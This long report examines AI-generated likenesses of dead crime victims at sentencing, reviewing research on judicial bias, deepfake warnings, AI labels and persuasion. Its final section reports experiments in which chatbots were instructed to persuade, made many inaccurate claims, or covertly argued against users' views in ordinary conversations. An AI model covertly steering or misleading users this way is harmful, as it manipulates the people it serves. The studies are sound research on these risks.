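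The earlier case had no detectable effect on the decisions, although it was the only legally relevant change of the two. The rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the unsympathetic defendant and the sympathetic one, but with so few judges, the true gap could be much smaller. The precedent was also fairly weak, and a stronger one might have influenced more judges, so the result does not show that judges ignore the law.

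The judges' written explanations discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. The judges may not have realized his or her character had influenced them, or they may have known they should not admit it. Either way, an appeals court that relied on the explanations would have missed the influence.

This is a problem for the usual presumption. If a likeness moved a judge who, unlike Lang, did not say so, the defendant would have almost no way to rebut the presumption.

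The presumption is too often wrong about how judges think for a court to rely on it. Courts keep it partly because it is convenient. Someone has to look at a disputed exhibit to rule on it, and if every look disqualified the judge, many cases would need a second judge. That may justify keeping the presumption for a stray remark in a contract dispute, but it is a poor reason to let the sentencing judge watch a likeness before deciding whether it was proper, particularly when the judge could read the script or ask a colleague to watch the video instead.

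These experiments used written materials, and none showed judges a victim impact statement. They establish that judges can be influenced by things they are supposed to disregard, but they do not measure how much a likeness would add to a sentence.

### Language models as judges and jurors

Researchers have also put language models in the place of judges and jurors. In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its decisions followed the precedent and did not vary with how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas the human judges' decisions had varied with sympathy and not with precedent. Changing the model's instructions did not make it decide more like the judges.

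In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 newer models as jurors, collecting 432,000 decisions on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and decided each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement left 68 to 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. When it did change a verdict, it often hurt the defendant. Five models became more lenient on average, and fifteen became harsher.

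Kahhale and colleagues' volunteers became more lenient after reading the defendant's statement, but they were sentencing a man whose guilt was settled. Wu's simulated jurors were still deciding whether the defendant was guilty, so an apology could look like a confession. The two results therefore don't contradict each other.

Wu also found that most models were more lenient toward defendants whose backgrounds suited the simulated juror's politics, and that simulated conservatives were harsher than simulated liberals. Wu notes that studies of human jurors have reported similar patterns. But the models' instructions included each juror's politics, and another language model had generated the jurors, the cases and the defendants' statements. The models may simply have reproduced patterns from training text about conservatives and liberals, including those studies.

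The disagreement between models is a more basic problem for anyone using them to predict human reactions. On Wu's 15-point scale of verdict severity, the defendants' statements lowered the average by 0.55 points with Gemini 3 Flash and raised it by 0.59 with Qwen3. Wu reports that some lawyers have begun to rehearse trials on simulated juries and revise what their clients will say. A lawyer might keep the emotional passages in a draft after testing it on Gemini 3 Flash but cut them after testing it on Qwen3, without learning from either test how a human jury would react.

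## Tests of instructions, warnings and labels

Judges often fail to ignore information that the law tells them to disregard. Jurors face the same task when a judge tells them to ignore something they should not have heard. Disclosure rules for AI similarly depend on people giving material the right weight once they know it is AI-generated. In experiments, instructions and warnings often reduce the influence of misleading material, but they seldom remove it.

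### Telling jurors to disregard evidence

The bluntest limiting instruction is what Sklansky (2015) calls an "instruction to disregard", which a judge gives after ruling testimony or an exhibit inadmissible. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and instructions to ignore it did not eliminate the effect, though they may have reduced it. In a 2000 review, Joel Lieberman and Jamie Arndt thought such instructions were relatively ineffective at best, and at worst made jurors pay more attention to the evidence they were told to ignore.

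Appeals courts have nevertheless kept treating the instruction as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, which tests remedies drawn from psychology.

The reason a judge gives for excluding evidence seems to affect whether jurors disregard it. In an experiment published in 1997, mock jurors disregarded evidence when the judge excluded it as not credible, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality. A juror who thinks a confession is true may see little justice in ignoring it because the police broke a rule. A judge who excludes a synthetic likeness can cite credibility, because the person shown never said the words. An instruction that explains this should work better than a bare order to ignore the video.

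The timing of instructions may also matter. Cush and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *The Influence of Limiting Instructions on Processing and Judgments*, gave mock jurors limiting instructions before the evidence, after it or not at all, and showed them either gruesome or neutral photographs. Those who heard the instructions first interpreted the evidence more in the defendant's favor and convicted less often than the other two groups. The gruesome photographs increased compassion for the victim and made the crime seem worse, but they did not change verdicts.

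### Why instructions fall short

One explanation is that the instruction usually comes too late. Bandes and Salerno argue that angry jurors may look for evidence that justifies their anger and play down the rest. If so, a photograph that angers a juror on Monday affects how she hears the testimony on Tuesday. When the judge tells her on Friday to ignore the photograph, she can do so and still have a distorted view of the testimony.

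People may also fail to notice the influence, like the Canadian students who thought they were just as fair after seeing photographs of a murder victim. People who believe a photograph didn't affect them see no reason to correct for it.

Jurors who suspect an influence have to guess how large it was, and may overcorrect. A juror determined not to pity a grieving family could end up treating them more coldly than if they had never spoken. Jurors may have overcorrected in Cush and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment. The photographs had not changed verdicts, so the instructions had no bias in the verdicts to remove, but jurors who heard them early still convicted less often. The instructions may instead have reminded these jurors to take the defense seriously, as jurors should.

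### Event, speaker and feeling

A notice that AI made a video could affect whether viewers believe that the event it describes happened, whose words they think they are hearing, and how they feel. It could affect one of these without affecting the others. The American Prospect describes a 2026 campaign video in which an AI-made James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reads his own old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appear in tiny letters in a corner. Viewers who miss them will wrongly believe that Talarico made the recording but will be right that he wrote the posts. In the Pelkey case, nobody in the courtroom thought that Pelkey had recorded the video, but the judge spoke of the sister's words as Pelkey's.

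### Warnings on a fake confession

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people believed that the event shown in a video had happened. In the first two experiments, 175 and 275 Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently shot in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admits taking a bribe. The researchers made a deepfake version by replacing the actor's face with another man's. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

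Before the video, some people read a specific warning that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), where zero meant "impossible to say". The table gives the average ratings in the second experiment and, in brackets, the share of people who thought Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

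| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 (86.5%) | 0.73 (62.5%) | 0.62 (47.1%) |
| Unaltered recording | 2.18 (89.7%) | 1.49 (82.1%) | 1.29 (65.8%) |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 (10.4%) | | |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the average rating 2.43 points above the control group's. The specific warning reduced that gap by about 63%, to 0.91 points. The remaining gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards. But only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.05. The first experiment, which had larger groups, found a gap of 0.96 standard deviations between people who saw the deepfake with a specific warning and the control group.

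Some people presumably did not believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at those who did. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who had read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. This is the most striking result, but it is weakened by the fact that the 52 appear to include people who answered only "maybe yes". Someone who is half convinced that a confession is fake still has some reason to treat it as evidence of guilt.

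A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a newer kind of deepfake. The researchers trained a video generator on three minutes of an actress telling an unrelated story, then used it to make a video of a vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing to eating meat. With the specific warning, the share who believed the confession because of the video fell from 87.5 to 56 percent. The experiment had no control group that did not see the confession, so it is harder to tell how much of the remaining belief came from the video.

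Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another difficulty, which they call nested fiction. Carter is fictional, so even his "real" confession is an actor's performance. Viewers may have treated the deepfake as they would a film, in which a character can be guilty even though the story is made up. No viewer's written explanation suggested this confusion, but people do not always explain their reasoning fully.

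The table also shows that the general reminder lowered guilt ratings even for the unaltered recording, although it did not make people more likely to call that recording fake. For this reason, Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. If judges routinely reminded juries that deepfakes exist, jurors might give genuine recordings less weight than they deserve.

### A fake witness and a missing explanation

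*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then saw a deepfake of a woman on a podcast claiming that she had recognized the driver as a local politician, Christian Whittaker. Before watching, some of them read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, so its content was probably false.

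The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, accounting for about 13 percent of the variation in the first and 6 percent in the second. People who read the warning still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who never saw the video. With about 250 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain this difference.

The second experiment also varied the woman's reputation. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect that the video had when she seemed respectable and viewers got no warning.

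Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the story. Someone drove the car, and viewers have no other suspect if it was not Whittaker, so they continue to suspect him. If that is right, a likeness of a dead person poses a particular problem, because nobody can tell the judge or jury what the victim would have said about his killer, even if the court tells them that he never spoke these words.

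By the same reasoning, a correction that supplies the truth should work better than a warning. An experiment with 2,085 people provides some support for this. It used fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician's reputation and in some cases eliminated it.

### Labels on AI-written arguments

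In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested labels on text. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

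Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, with an estimated rise of 0.11 points and a plausible range from a fall of 1.73 to a rise of 1.96. The label therefore probably removed no more than about a fifth of the argument's effect. Among participants who were told who wrote the argument, 92 percent believed what they were told. Older participants responded about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

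Lawyers should be careful with this result. Gallegos's readers could reasonably ignore the label, because an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, but "I forgive him" means one thing from the victim and another from the victim's sister. A judge who attended to the message of the Pelkey video and not its author, as those readers did with their arguments, would be making a serious mistake.

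The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have canceled out some distrust. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes other studies, by Ji and Zhang, in which messages correcting health misinformation were less persuasive when labeled "AI-written," although strong arguments partly made up for this. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of label on AI-made media. Clark and Lewandowsky report that the labels in that study reduced belief in the content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it.

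### Labels and emotion

Few of these experiments measured what people felt. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three that did, with 2,580 Americans. In the last, 1,494 people read an appeal for climate action. Some saw only the text, some also saw a realistic AI-made picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, and some saw the picture with a label identifying it as AI-made.

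The labeled picture increased fear, sadness, guilt and despair by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the text alone. The increase was nearly the same among people who saw no label, whether they thought the picture was a photograph or suspected that it was AI-made. The researchers excluded the 34 people who saw the label but did not identify the picture as AI-made, so inattention to the label cannot explain the result.

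The label did affect what people thought of the sender. Those who saw the labeled picture trusted the sender about 0.6 points less than those who read only the text, and felt more pressured. Perhaps as a result, they were no more willing to accept personal sacrifices for the climate. A judge could similarly be moved by a likeness and resent the attempt to move him, so a strong feeling would not necessarily change the length of the sentence.

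Research on politicians has found similar effects. In 2026 Hameleers and colleagues published *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, based on experiments in the United States and the Netherlands. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. This conflicts with the more encouraging fact-check experiment, perhaps because the videos or the corrections differed. The bad feelings had largely faded within a week, though, which is an argument against passing sentence minutes after showing a video.

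There is also evidence that a label can weaken emotion. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, another review, describes research in which people reported stronger emotions from the same piece of video art or music when they thought a human had made it. This may not apply in court, because a gallery audience is partly responding to the artist, while people in a courtroom are mourning a real man whose death is just as sad when software has drawn his face.

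### A likeness that announces itself

The studies asked different questions, and none of them asked the one that matters most for a synthetic likeness.

| Study | Belief about the event | Belief about the source | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Whether the person shown was guilty | Whether the video was a deepfake | No |
| Spearing and colleagues | Whether the accused man was guilty | Whether the video was a deepfake | No |
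| Gallegos and colleagues | No | Whether a human or an AI wrote the message | No |
| Bünzli and Eppler | No | Whether the picture was AI-made, and trust in the sender | Fear, sadness, guilt and despair |
| Hameleers and colleagues | No | Whether the footage was real | Negative feelings toward the politician |

The third column mostly covers how the item was made, not whose opinion it expresses. The disclosure in the Pelkey video had the same gap. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) records that the figure explained that it "uses my picture and my voice profile", then thanked the people who had come to the hearing. The word "my" presented the speaker as Pelkey, and the opening did not disclose that his sister had written the script. A viewer could believe all of it and still conclude that the software had recovered what Pelkey thought.

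In the deepfake experiments, many viewers still relied on what they heard after being warned that the footage was fake and, in Spearing's work, that its content was probably false. A family's disclosure is usually gentler, since the family admits that the video is artificial while implying that the message is true. It would be surprising if such a disclosure did more to stop viewers from relying on the message.

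However, none of these researchers tested judges. Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers had almost no other evidence when they judged Carter, and their warning seemed to come from a social media platform, which many of them may not have trusted. A judge at a sentencing knows who made the video, can question the family and may have heard hours of other evidence. Viewers in the deepfake experiments were also deciding whether someone had done something, not whether a dead man would have forgiven his killer. Bünzli and Eppler's pictures showed ruined cities, and knowing that an image is artificial might weaken the effect of a familiar face more or less than it weakens the effect of such pictures.

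A direct test would show everyone the same likeness and vary only the notice. One group would learn that AI had made the video. Another would read, "His sister wrote these words. He never said them, and nobody knows whether he would have." Researchers would ask viewers what the victim thought of the defendant and how they know. If many people in the second group still answered that the victim had forgiven the defendant, the Arizona panel's view that no disclaimer could cure the error would have experimental support. If hardly any did, a court could use a similar notice to prevent much of the misattribution, though it would still have to deal with the emotional effect of the face and voice.

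## The arguments for and against admitting synthetic likenesses

Experiments could establish how often a synthetic likeness misleads people who know it is artificial, but not how much of that risk a defendant should bear so that a grieving family can be heard. Lawyers and scholars have argued about the second question since the Pelkey video became public, and they hold roughly three positions.

### Three positions

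Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, thought courts should generally allow statements like the Pelkey video, subject to "reasonable limitations" set by the trial judge. In *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, a post on the legal blog the Volokh Conspiracy, Cassell (2025) called the video a "useful technological innovation". His main argument is that the law already lets relatives give the judge information about who the victim was, and a likeness builds on that.

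The examples in Libertarian Guide's reprint of the post include a 1994 Utah statute that lets prosecutors in a homicide case show a photograph of the victim alive, and *People v. Dykes* (2009), in which the California Supreme Court approved an eight-minute video of a victim and his family at Disneyland. Cassell could also cite the Arizona Legislature's *13-4428. Victim's discretion; form of statement* (2023), which lets victims choose whether to speak, write or send a recording in "any other video or digital media" available to the court. A cautious judge who took his view might require the video to be short, with an advance copy for the defense and a plain statement of who wrote the words.

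Other lawyers would let families show real footage and say what they believe about the victim, provided they speak as themselves. The Arizona appeals court's ruling leaves families with roughly this option. Jules Epstein, a law professor at Temple University, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An AI-generated video of a dead victim was used* (2025) that judges could exclude an AI-generated video of the victim and ask relatives what the victim might have said, though he thought judges also had discretion to allow the video.

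The strictest view is that no likeness belongs in court, whatever words it speaks. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, wrote that "the courtroom should not be a séance". The legal scholar Patricia Williams makes the most careful case for this view in The Yale Review's *When AI Speaks for the Dead*, arguing that the silence death leaves is the measure of the harm, and that the living should not "finish the unfinished sentences of the dead". On her account, a likeness hides part of what the crime did by making an absent man seem present.

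The second and third positions lead to the same conclusion about the Pelkey video but differ on a likeness that reads words the victim wrote.

### The right to be heard and the family's healing

Cassell writes that in a homicide case the relatives take the victim's place as his representative. That is a good reason to let them speak, but a representative normally acts under his or her own name. For example, an executor who sells a dead man's house signs as executor and would commit forgery by signing as the dead man. The Arizona statute lets a relative choose video over paper, but that choice doesn't settle whose words the video may present.

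The argument that synthetic likenesses help grieving families heal is stronger than critics tend to admit. Stacey Wales had to hide her feelings through two trials to avoid influencing the jury, and she looked forward to the sentencing as her first chance to react. In a story carried by OPB, she told the reporter that making the video of her brother was "very cathartic". Her teenage son heard his uncle's likeness say goodbye, and she was able to look at photographs of her brother again.

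Most of these benefits did not depend on showing the likeness to a judge. Wales found it healing to work on the voice, the beard and the laugh, which she could have done at home. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy*, suggest that therapists might treat making an avatar of the dead as a form of art therapy, or use avatars in the "empty chair" exercise, in which a mourner addresses an imagined person. They consider five ethical objections and find none decisive, partly because a clinical setting reduces the risks. A courtroom lacks that protection, and the defendant bears the consequences of using an avatar there.

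A clinic cannot give a family public recognition, though. Balls & Strikes, which opposes AI victim statements, reports that most survivors who take part in criminal proceedings mainly want others to acknowledge their pain publicly. A judge could meet much of that need by letting the family play the video after announcing the sentence. The son would still hear the goodbye in open court, and the video could not lengthen the prison term. This would not satisfy a family that wanted to influence the sentence, but that aim is different from healing and needs its own defense.

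### Whether judges can discount what is artificial

Epstein thought people should assume that an experienced judge "can separate the emotionality" of a video from its message, though he would analyze a jury case very differently. The experiments in which judges failed to disregard improper material make this assumption doubtful. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from information, which holds that a likeness conveys something a relative's words can't. A judge who discounted everything artificial in the Pelkey video would set aside the moving face, the voice and the suggestion that Pelkey was speaking. Only Wales's belief about her brother would remain, and she could have stated it in a sentence.

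Trained lawyers also seem to hear things in the video that were not in its script. Cassell wrote that the figure "appeared to ask the judge for leniency", and Williams, on the opposite side, described it as "pleading for lenience". In the passages quoted in news reports, the figure talks about forgiveness but never mentions the sentence. Williams also quotes Mel McDonald, a retired judge from the same county, who was impressed because the dead victim was usually "the person you didn't hear from" at a sentencing. McDonald spoke as if the court had now heard from him. These are only three people, and Cassell and Williams might have inferred a plea for leniency from a sister's statement too.

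It can still be appropriate for a judge to respond emotionally to an exhibit. Bandes and Salerno propose asking which emotion the exhibit evokes, how that emotion affects deliberation, and what the deliberation is supposed to accomplish. Part of a sentencing judge's job is to assess the harm, so sadness at a sister's tears can help, because the tears are part of that harm. Anger is more likely than sadness to make the judge discount evidence for the defense.

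The Pelkey video probably evoked warmth and admiration more than anger. Nobody knows whether Pelkey would have forgiven his killer, Horcasitas, so a judge who admires him for doing so may be responding to something that never happened. If Pelkey had forgiven him, that admiration might have been useful, because it would have told the judge something about the person who died. False attribution can therefore make an otherwise informative emotion misleading. Warmth evoked by real footage of Pelkey laughing does not have this problem, because the footage shows how he really laughed.

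### Words that nobody can confirm

Wales had not forgiven Horcasitas herself. "I'm not there yet," she said in the interview that OPB carried, although she could hear her brother's voice in her head saying "I forgive him." This counts in her favor, because she wrote a kinder speech than she could have given for herself. Balls & Strikes calls the forgiveness a "contrived display of magnanimity" that helped the family get the maximum sentence, but offers no evidence that she planned it that way. Her honesty does make attribution more important, because the judge would have heard no forgiveness if she had spoken only for herself, and its value therefore depended on the judge accepting it as Pelkey's.

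Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told the same reporter that statements which truly try to represent a dead victim are "probably the least objectionable use" of AI to create false videos. That is fair, but he was comparing them with malicious deepfakes, which is a low standard.

Williams asks what would have happened if Pelkey's likeness had cited his religion to beg for the defendant's execution. A supporter of likenesses could answer that a judge should exclude a vengeful script as inflammatory. But courts would then admit a likeness only if relatives imagined the victim as merciful, even though a relative who remembers an angry man may know him just as well. Such a rule might not protect defendants either, since nobody can tell whether the forgiveness helped or hurt Horcasitas at sentencing.

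### Consent of the dead

Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, point out that most dead people never agreed to let anyone simulate them. They discuss a proposal that makers should get consent from the person during life or, failing that, from the next of kin. Consent from the next of kin provides almost no check in court, where they may also have written the script. Relatives may also disagree. A widow who wants mercy and parents who want the maximum sentence could each commission a likeness of the same man asking for the outcome they prefer.

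Consent to one use does not imply consent to another. Spitale and Germani give the example of someone who would not mind relatives reading a diary after their death but would object to an AI making new statements from it. Some people refuse in advance. Williams describes the musician Anderson .Paak, who has a tattoo asking that nobody release posthumous albums or songs under his name. A court should honor a refusal that clear, and doing so would mean accepting that a dead person's wishes about their own voice still count.

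One argument for admitting synthetic likenesses is that people already speak for the dead without written permission. A son giving a eulogy may say that his mother would have hated the flowers. But the mourners know he is guessing and can disagree with him.

Consent also addresses only the wrong to the victim. If Pelkey had signed a form allowing his sister to write speeches for his likeness, he would have had less to complain about, but Horcasitas would still have had the same complaint, that the judge relied on an invented statement about a shooting Pelkey never discussed.

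### Cross-examination

In Australia, relatives of a dead victim generally describe only the harm they suffered themselves, and defense lawyers may question them about it. Metzger and Kirchengast (2025), in *Why a US court allowed a dead man to deliver his own*, conclude that these restrictions would in practice keep an AI avatar out, partly because nobody could cross-examine it.

This objection is weaker in Arizona, where victims cannot be cross-examined at sentencing. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-4426.01. Sentencing; victims' right to be heard*, victims do not speak as witnesses and need not disclose their statements to either side or submit them to the court. Horcasitas's lawyer could not have cross-examined Wales if she had read the script herself, so it is unclear what the defense lost because the likeness could not be questioned.

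The likeness did make it harder for the defense to respond. The same statute gives both sides the chance to "explain, support or deny" what a victim says. If a sister says her brother would have forgiven the defendant, a lawyer can reply that the two had barely spoken for years, and the judge will see why her guess might be wrong. When the brother himself appears to forgive the defendant, the lawyer has to argue that the man on the screen is wrong about his own feelings, which few lawyers would want to do in front of his mother.

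The disclosure rule is also a problem for Cassell's side. Advance notice is probably the most useful limit a judge could impose, but an Arizona family could cite this statute and refuse to hand over the video. The judge would then have to hold that due process overrides the statute, or let the family choose between giving notice and reading the script aloud.

### Money, race and appearance

Wales had unusual help from her husband and their business partner, Scott Yentzer, who combined several AI tools over a few days. A family without such help might have to pay for the work. Spitale and Germani report that sophisticated video avatars can cost thousands of dollars, but that Chinese startups were selling basic ones for about three dollars, so price may not remain the main obstacle. Some families will still lack a clear recording of the victim's voice, and some victims have nobody to make a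 video.

One argument for admitting likenesses is equality. Justice Powell worried in *Booth* that a defendant's fate might depend on how well the victim's relatives spoke, and a likeness could help a family who struggle to speak in court. Wales struggled to write her own statement. But AI could also help such a family without imitating the dead, by turning their notes into a clear statement for a relative or the prosecutor to read. Australian prosecutors sometimes read written statements aloud in this way.

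Vernellia Randall, a retired law professor, is more concerned about race. In *Simulated Victims, Real Consequences*, she argues that American courts already treat white victims as more fully human than Black and Brown victims, and that likenesses would widen the difference. The family can adjust the victim's voice and manner to win sympathy, while the defendant appears as he is. A note on the essay discloses that ChatGPT helped draft it. Her prediction is plausible, but she has no measurements of how people respond to likenesses of different races. Real photographs and grieving relatives can trigger the same bias, so her argument also applies to much of what courts already allow.

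An AI-generated likeness lets its makers change how someone looks. Wales's husband and Yentzer trimmed Pelkey's beard and removed the sunglasses from his hat because these had caused technical problems. Those changes were harmless, but the same tools could make a victim slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned, and a judge who had never met the victim would not notice. In AM 590 The Answer's *From AI avatars to virtual reality crime scenes*, Cynthia Godsoe, a Brooklyn law professor, asked whether a video might similarly exaggerate a suspect's height, weight or skin color. Families can choose flattering photographs too, but those show how the person really looked.

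Supporters could answer that likenesses might help the victims whom courts now neglect. A family whose son appears in the file only as a mugshot could show him as they knew him. Real pictures would do this better if the family has any. If not, a still portrait presented under the family's name would help without attributing any words to him.

### Likenesses for the defense

Defense lawyers have begun to use immersive technology too. In December 2024, Florida judge Andrew Siegel used a virtual reality headset to see a confrontation from the viewpoint of a man who had waved a loaded gun at wedding guests. The man claimed self-defense, but the judge rejected the claim, according to Newsday. The simulation showed a living defendant's account, so the judge knew whose version he was seeing.

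A closer parallel would be a defendant who offers an AI video of his dead mother asking the judge for mercy. The video might be more relevant than many victim statements, since his upbringing can affect how much he is to blame. Yet most judges would probably see at once that he, or someone helping him, had written her lines. If that is a good reason to exclude the video, it is an equally good reason to exclude an AI video of a victim.

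Supporters of likenesses could be consistent and accept both videos, but the hearing might then become a contest between likenesses of two dead people, neither of whom had said anything about the case. Supporters could instead argue that only victims' families have a statutory right to choose the form of their statement. But that right concerns the medium, and it would be odd for the side asking for punishment to have more freedom to invent speech than the defendant.

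The Arizona ruling relied on due process, which protects defendants, so a prosecutor who objected to a synthetic likeness of the defendant's mother would need another ground, such as the rule in *Kelly* that relevance has a similar meaning for both sides. Even without the likeness, the defendant can offer real evidence, such as an aunt's account of how his mother raised him, and he can ask for mercy himself.

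### One message delivered five ways

Suppose a speeding driver hits a man named Daniel, who dies a week later. At the sentencing, the judge hears this message: "I forgive the driver, and I hope he can go home to his children soon." The table shows how supporters of each position would probably treat five ways of delivering it. Some answers are inferences from the reasons those supporters give.

| Delivery | Admit with limits | Real footage and relatives as themselves | Exclude all likenesses |
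|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's sister speaks for herself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She says what Daniel would have said | Yes | Yes, as her belief | Yes, though probably not in Australia |
| An actor plays Daniel | Doubtful | No | No |
| A likeness reads a new script | Yes | No | No |
| A likeness reads Daniel's own letter | Yes | Disputed | No |

When Daniel's sister speaks for herself, "I" refers to her. The judge can see how hard it is for her to forgive the driver and learn something about the harm from that. If she doesn't forgive the driver, as Wales did not forgive Horcasitas, she cannot honestly say "I forgive you" when speaking for herself.

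She can still say, "Daniel would have forgiven him." This may move the judge more than her own forgiveness would. It is also less certain, but the judge knows she is guessing. Williams thought the ethical boundaries would have been much clearer if Wales had spoken this way. The Australian practice seems too strict here, since a judge can weigh the statement as a guess.

When an actor speaks as Daniel, "I" refers to Daniel and the court no longer sees the sister. A gifted actor might make the judge cry, but the actor's own tears show his skill and are not evidence of the harm. His unfamiliar face at least reminds everyone that they are watching a performance. Cassell's argument does little to support using an actor, because an actor cannot show the court what Daniel was like.

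A likeness reading the same script removes that reminder. The judge sees Daniel's face and hears something close to his voice, so the emotional force probably rises, although no experiment has measured by how much. The words are still his sister's, and a notice in the corner of the screen shares the judge's attention with everything else in view. Cassell would allow this version, but it would not be allowed under the other two positions.

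Now suppose Daniel wrote the message in the hospital, two days before he died. The words are his and concern the crash, so nobody has to guess whether he forgave the driver. Spitale and Germani mention limiting avatars to words the person recorded, and a likeness that read only Daniel's message would respect that limit. Someone who objects only to invented words might therefore admit it. Williams's objection would remain, because Daniel would still seem to be in the room.

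The likeness would also have to say the words in some tone, and Daniel left no instructions about tone. "I forgive the driver" can sound warm, exhausted or dutiful, and the software or his sister would determine which. A judge who holds the middle position should therefore exclude this version too, though the case against it is much weaker than for a new script. The judge can read the letter, and Daniel's sister can read it aloud in a voice that nobody will mistake for his. If Daniel had recorded the message on his phone in the hospital, the judge could watch it under all three positions.

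## Which courtroom safeguards carry over to persuasive AI

A judge can refuse to watch Daniel's likeness and ask his sister to speak instead. Outside court, political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and activists have used AI likenesses of dead people to speak in public disputes. No judge screens these uses, but some of a court's safeguards could still help. Which ones would help depends on how AI persuades people. Researchers have measured this far more thoroughly for chatbots than for likenesses.

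### How chatbots change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

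The researchers varied the models and their instructions, and used another AI model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |
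| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Varied |

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point of persuasion. Factual claims seem to matter much more. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while reframing the issue in moral terms worked less well than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. In the most persuasive setups, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. If so, a rule against false claims would not remove the main source of the chatbots' influence.

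Speed and length also help AI persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved it 4.6 points more. But the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a chatbot produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

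Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

Researchers had paid all these participants to sit through a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those effects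 amount to changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot found an opportunity to deliver its message in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Low exposure only partly explains the weak result, because the estimated effect on people who did get the message was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. A sentencing hearing is more like the single open conversation, since a judge cannot switch to an unrelated subject.

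### Arguments and faces

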